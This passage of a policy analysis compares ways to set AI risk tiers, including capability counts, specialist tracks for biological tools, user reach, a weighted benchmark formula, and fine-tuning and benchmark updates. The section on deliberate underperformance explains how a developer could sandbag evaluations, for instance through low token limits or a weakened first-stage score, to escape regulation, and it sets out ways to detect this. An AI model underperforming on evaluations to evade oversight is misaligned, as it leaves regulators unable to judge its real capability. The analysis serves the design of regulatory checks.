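Aguirre's risk tiers resemble a combined score because they count how many of three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) a system has to a high degree. The Future of Life Institute's version of the scheme uses the same three properties.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; may include a safety case that national authorities approve |
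| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees the bound, plus requirements such as a non-removable off switch |
| RT-4 | Also above 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

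The prohibition in RT-4 would last until an international agreement lifted the limits on compute.

If none of the invented systems can act on its own, the specialist is strong only in intelligence and the small generalist only in generality, so both fall in RT-1 and tie again. The duties in RT-1 depend on risk and use, so an authority could demand a safety case for the specialist and nothing for the small generalist, but it could not base that difference on the tier alone. The broad advanced system falls in RT-2 and would move to RT-3 if its developer made it autonomous.

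The count can also overstate danger. Aguirre lists MuZero, a game-playing program, as strong in both generality and intelligence. That puts it in RT-2, so its developer would have to register it before training and get a safety case approved before release.

Aguirre also proposes strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, so a developer would pay for harm even if it had not been careless. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive. The specialist would qualify as narrow, so this rule would miss it, just as an entry condition would. But the rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to convince an agency or an accredited auditor. That could help with any generality test, because the developer knows far more than the regulator about what went into the model.

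### A track for specialists

An entry condition lets through at least one real system, the protein-design model ESM3. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compared ESM3's functions with seven steps towards a biological attack and judged that it could make four of them easier. They based these judgements on the model's documentation and took no measurements. They acknowledge that the seven-step scheme compresses large practical barriers, such as getting materials and laboratory access, into a single step.

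Qureshi and colleagues offer four remedies. The European Commission could read "generality" broadly enough to include a model that does many different tasks within protein biology, and then designate ESM3 as posing systemic risk. It could revise its guidelines to the same effect. The EU could amend the AI Act so that a model can be classified as posing systemic risk even if it isn't general-purpose. Or it could use other laws, such as export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. They think designation is the easiest remedy in the short term, and would prefer to combine it with new guidelines.

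Stretching the definition would be quick, but it would make the word "general" less useful. If several tasks within protein biology count as a wide range, a model that forecasts rain, wind and storms might qualify too, and the duties for general-purpose models would then apply to harmless narrow systems. An amendment would take much longer, but it would let the Commission regulate a dangerous specialist model without calling it general.

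A specialist track doesn't have to cover every narrow system. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an index that rated 57 of the most advanced biological tools, with 13 in a red category of high concern and 15 in an amber category for case-by-case follow-up. A regulator that followed these ratings would leave the other 29, about half, alone. RAND also notes that existing assessments are mostly static, so a track built on them would need regular updates.

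Specialized AI tools have to be evaluated differently from general models. Evaluators can ask a language model questions about known threats, but having a biological tool design a new virus and then finding out how virulent it was would be dangerous and expensive. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* therefore recommends that governments start with recurring reviews of the published literature. Such reviews are safe, but they can find only abilities that somebody has already tested and written about. For the riskiest tools, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on regulation in the UK, mentions giving unrestricted access only to researchers with relevant expertise. That would do little about tools that developers have already released for anyone to download.

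The main drawback of separate tracks is that some systems could fit either one. A developer that fine-tunes a language model on biology could argue that the model belongs in either track, and will prefer the more lenient one. The regulator could remove this incentive by letting both tracks apply to the same system, though some developers would then have to do two assessments.

### The number of users as a second criterion

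A regulator could use something other than generality as a second criterion. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose "reach", the number of people who interact directly with a model. They are mainly concerned with bias. If a chatbot tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it, the effect on one user is small, but the effect on millions of users could shift public opinion, even if the chatbot is not especially capable.

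Suppose the specialist has 3,000 users, the small generalist 40 million and the broad advanced system 60 million, and the threshold is 10 million. The small generalist and the broad advanced system are above it, and the specialist is far below. An entry condition based on generality would sort the three systems the same way, but the small generalist's place in the tier is easier to defend when the threshold is based on users, provided that its duties concern bias and misinformation rather than biological weapons. Röttger and colleagues consider the risks from reach less severe than those from frontier capabilities, but almost certainly already present.

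Reach is a poor guide to the risk of deliberate misuse, since a small group of attackers needs only one copy of a model. With gradual loss of control, the concern is how much of society comes to depend on a system. Reach may be more useful to a regulator than a breadth score for judging that risk, because nobody depends on a model that nobody uses, however broad it is.

Counting users also avoids disputes over which abilities to list. Each month, providers would report how many registered users had sent a model more than a set number of requests, and how many separate internet addresses had sent that many without a registered account. They would also report the customers who connect to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use it. One such customer may run an app with a million users, so API figures alone can greatly understate reach. Röttger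 and colleagues would therefore also collect figures from the companies that run the apps, and accept some double counting.

They expect a provider would have to report once it had thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of providers. They expect reach would become relevant to a model's tier at millions of users. They could not set exact numbers because the data do not exist yet, so they suggest collecting reports for several months first. Downloads and news coverage would not be adequate substitutes. Surveys would not be either, because users often don't know which model they are using.

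The biggest drawback of counting users is that a developer can test breadth before release but only learns the number of users afterwards. That number can also fall, and it would leave out people who run a model privately on their own computers.

### A weighted score for the EU

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) give a formula that combines several benchmarks into one score. They designed it for the EU's stricter tier, so they assume that a model already counts as general-purpose.

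They collected results for 33 models on four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has exam questions from many subjects, GPQA-diamond has very hard science questions, MATH-level-5 has the hardest of five levels of mathematics problems, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. The first principal component of these results explained 69% of the variance and supplies the weights. If M, G, L and H are a model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, written as fractions from 0 to 1, its score is:

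score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

The regulator would choose a reference model it considers borderline and use that model's score as the threshold. The example uses GPT-4o, whose results were 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902. The formula gives 1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25, or 0.98, and the exact weights give 0.99. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reach this threshold.

The weights look unequal mainly because results vary more on some benchmarks than on others. With this adjusted for, each benchmark contributes between 23% and 26% of the total. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore offer a simpler version, close to a plain average, and think it would lose very little. It would also be much easier to explain to a developer.

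Neither version detects uneven ability. A hypothetical model with results of 0.80, 0.75, 0.95 and 0 would score 2.08 + 2.45 + 2.19 + 0 − 5.25, or about 1.47, and pass comfortably even though it could not complete a single programming task. A model could get zero on any one of the four benchmarks and still pass if it were perfect on the other three. The formula does require a little breadth, because a model that got zero on two benchmarks could score at most 0.62, which is too low to pass.

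A measure of generality is defective if it ignores a model's weakness in one area, such as coding. Ignoring that gap can help in a risk tier, though, because a developer then cannot get a model out of the tier just by making it fail at coding. A regulator could detect the gap by placing a model in the tier only if it reaches a minimum coding score, but developers could then avoid the tier by keeping the model's score below that minimum.

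#### Staged testing

To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing models in stages, with illustrative cut-offs. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is not tested further. The rest are tested on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the cut-offs are 40% and 45%. Only models that pass these are given the remaining tests and an overall score. The remaining tests would eventually include two expensive ones, in which agents fix real software and build machine-learning systems.

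In the published results, the first stage would eliminate 19 of the 33 models. The second would eliminate three more if failing either test were enough. The remaining 11 include all nine that reach the threshold, so testing in stages would have avoided running the later tests on two-thirds of the models without changing any outcome. The hypothetical model with no coding ability would also pass both early stages, because neither includes coding.

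#### Robustness checks

Hobbhahn and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how much the ranking changed when they altered the data. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs.

| Change | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points | 0.97 |
| Random errors of 5 points | 0.91 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
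| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.81 |

For errors of 10 points, the proposal prints two values, 0.72 and 0.82, without saying which is right.

These figures are reassuring about the overall ranking but less so about the threshold. The models range from Llama 2 to OpenAI's o3-mini, so most pairs are easy to put in order. A developer, though, needs to know whether its model crosses the threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and would have crossed it with another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond, which is less than the smallest random error in the checks.

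DeepSeek-R1 shows how badly a test can mismeasure a model. It scored −2.66, below two small Llama models and far below the 1.83 of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company. R1 is a reasoning model that kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this and say there may be other cases. One is probably QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, which got 81% on HumanEval but 3% on MMLU-Pro, below the 10% expected from guessing randomly among ten options.

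The table also lists Llama 2 7B, a weak model from 2023, at 73% on the hardest mathematics problems, ahead of DeepSeek-V3 at 66%. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled in a few missing results with estimates and present the work as a proof of concept. But the faulty results also went into the PCA, so they may have distorted the weights. A regulator should investigate any score that is below chance or far out of line with similar models before using the data to set a rule.

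### Deliberate underperformance

A developer could deliberately produce a result like R1's, for example by setting the token limit too low. How much capability the developer would have to hide depends on the threshold's design. If the entry condition requires level 2 in three domains, the broad advanced system could escape it by scoring below level 2 in only two, perhaps planning and persuasion, while remaining an expert in biology and coding. Under the peak rule, it would have to score below level 4 in all four domains. With separate tracks, those two low scores would move it to the specialist track, where its biology score would still bring strict duties.

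Staged testing makes the EU proposal easier to manipulate. The highest-scoring model, o3-mini, had an overall score of 3.11. To bring this below 0.99 through GPQA-diamond alone, its developer would have to lower that result from 66% to less than 2%, which would look suspicious on a test where guessing gets about 25%. But lowering its MMLU-Pro result from 79% to 64% would end testing at the first stage, before the overall score is calculated. A regulator could prevent this by requiring a model to fail two unrelated tests before testing stops, though weak models would have to take a few more tests.

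Several signs can reveal underperformance. A model might do worse on the official tests than its developer advertises, or much worse on private questions than on similar public ones. It might also miss easy questions in a domain while answering harder ones. The generality measure based on difficulty curves would detect this last pattern, and may be more useful for that than for setting a tier. None of these signs proves intent, since ordinary gaps in ability and faulty test software can also produce them.

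Hobbhahn and colleagues rely partly on reputation, because customers see benchmark results and a low score makes a model look bad. This works less well for a model that a company uses only internally. They would also forbid developers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. Finally, they would let the regulator's result override the developer's if the regulator got much better performance with the same methods. The override is the strongest of these measures, but the regulator would need access to the model and staff who are good at getting the best performance from it.

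### Broad systems assembled from narrow models

Four specialist systems, each at level 5 in a different domain and level 1 in the rest, would each fail a breadth test. Combined with a program that sent each request to the right specialist, they would reach level 5 in every domain. Keep The Future Human, which recommends building general systems this way, notes that only the whole would be both highly general and highly capable. Aguirre's tiers would therefore have to apply to the assembled system, because each part might be rated RT-1 or lower.

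Developers are already connecting general agents to specialist tools. RAND tested whether seven agents could choose suitable biological tools for a task, then studied how the agents worked with two tools, including ESM3. An assembled system may be able to do things that none of its components can do, in which case the component scores understate its capability. Evaluators can detect this by comparing the system's results with those of its best component in each domain.

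The remedy is to test the system people will use and make whoever assembles it responsible for the result. Testing costs would rise quickly with the number of combinations. Seven agents and the 57 tools in RAND's index would make 399 pairs, and combining tools would add more cases. A regulator would have to concentrate on the most dangerous tools and the most capable agents. It would also struggle to find private users who assemble systems from downloaded parts, so duties on the dangerous components would still matter.

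### Tools and fine-tuning

A model's category can also depend on the software around it. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from about 70% to 100% with different software, so a threshold of 80% would have put the same model below the line in one test and above it in the other. Fixing the tools in advance makes results comparable between models but can understate what users will achieve. A regulator could run the tests once with standard tools and once with the best widely available tools, and use the higher result to set the tier. This would roughly double the cost of testing, and the regulator would have to repeat the second run as tools improved.

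Fine-tuning changes the model, so the regulator needs to decide when a modified model requires new tests. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, suggest comparing ability scores before and after the change. The comparison could add up the sizes of the changes across all abilities, counting gains and losses alike, or use only the largest single change.

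Suppose a developer fine-tunes the small generalist on biology, and its scores go from 2, 2, 2 and 2 to 5, 2, 2 and 2. Both the total change and the largest change are 3. If the developer had instead improved every score by 0.75, the total change would still be 3, but the largest would be only 0.75. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the total because it covers every ability and because successive changes in the same direction add up. A regulator concerned about dangerous peaks would do better with the largest change, since an expert-level jump in biology matters more than a slight improvement in everything.

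Neither calculation would work if the list of abilities left out the one that changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues use the same four domains as the Joint Research Centre's framework for identifying general-purpose models, and biology is not among them. They acknowledge that a model could improve at a few specific tasks without its profile changing much. Their alternative is to compare the two versions' answers to individual questions, including the probability each version gives to every option. This can reveal a narrow change, but only if the test includes questions on the affected subject. A regulator would therefore still need a direct test of biological capability.

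Retesting every modified model would be a burden, especially for small companies, so Pacchiardi and colleagues look for indicators that are easier to measure, such as the amount of compute or data used in the modification. None is reliable yet, because some fine-tuning methods achieve a similar effect with much less compute than others, and removing a skill is easier than adding one. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose experiments to find out which indicators predict a change in ability, such as storing several models' parameters at lower and lower precision and measuring the loss in ability. Until such experiments find a reliable indicator, a compute threshold for modifications would be easy to apply but could miss a change that uses little compute and has a large effect.

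### Worn-out benchmarks

Hobbhahn and colleagues would count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. But if 5% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model would score about 95% and the benchmark would never count as saturated, so the proposal lets the regulator lower the ceiling. Hobbhahn and colleagues already suspected in 2025 that HumanEval no longer separated the leading models.

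They recommend updating the benchmarks, thresholds and test instructions every six months, with help from a group of experts. If a benchmark costs too much to run, perhaps more than $1,000 per model, they suggest using a fixed subset of its questions. With that limit, testing 33 models on six benchmarks would cost at most $198,000 per update, plus staff time. A large regulator could afford this.

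A nine-month training run would overlap with at least one update to the threshold, so a developer could not be sure at the start which tier its model would end up in. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by announcing each new threshold well before it applied, but the threshold would then be older when it took effect.

Updating the reference model can also change the tier of a model that has not changed. If the regulator replaced GPT-4o with o1-preview as the reference model, the threshold would rise from 0.99 to 2.79, and seven of the nine models in the tier would fall below it, including DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This follows from the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which changes as the most advanced models improve. But a model that could help someone make a weapon can still do so after a competitor releases a better model. A regulator can keep such models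 covered by setting separate, fixed thresholds for dangerous abilities.

New benchmarks are also a problem because scores from different sets of tests are not comparable. The regulator could run a few older models on both the old and new tests to link the two scales. It could also use the demand levels from the Joint Research Centre's framework, which are meant to keep the same scale when the questions change. Someone would have to rate every new question and check the ratings against human results, and the scale would still need questions hard enough for the newest models.
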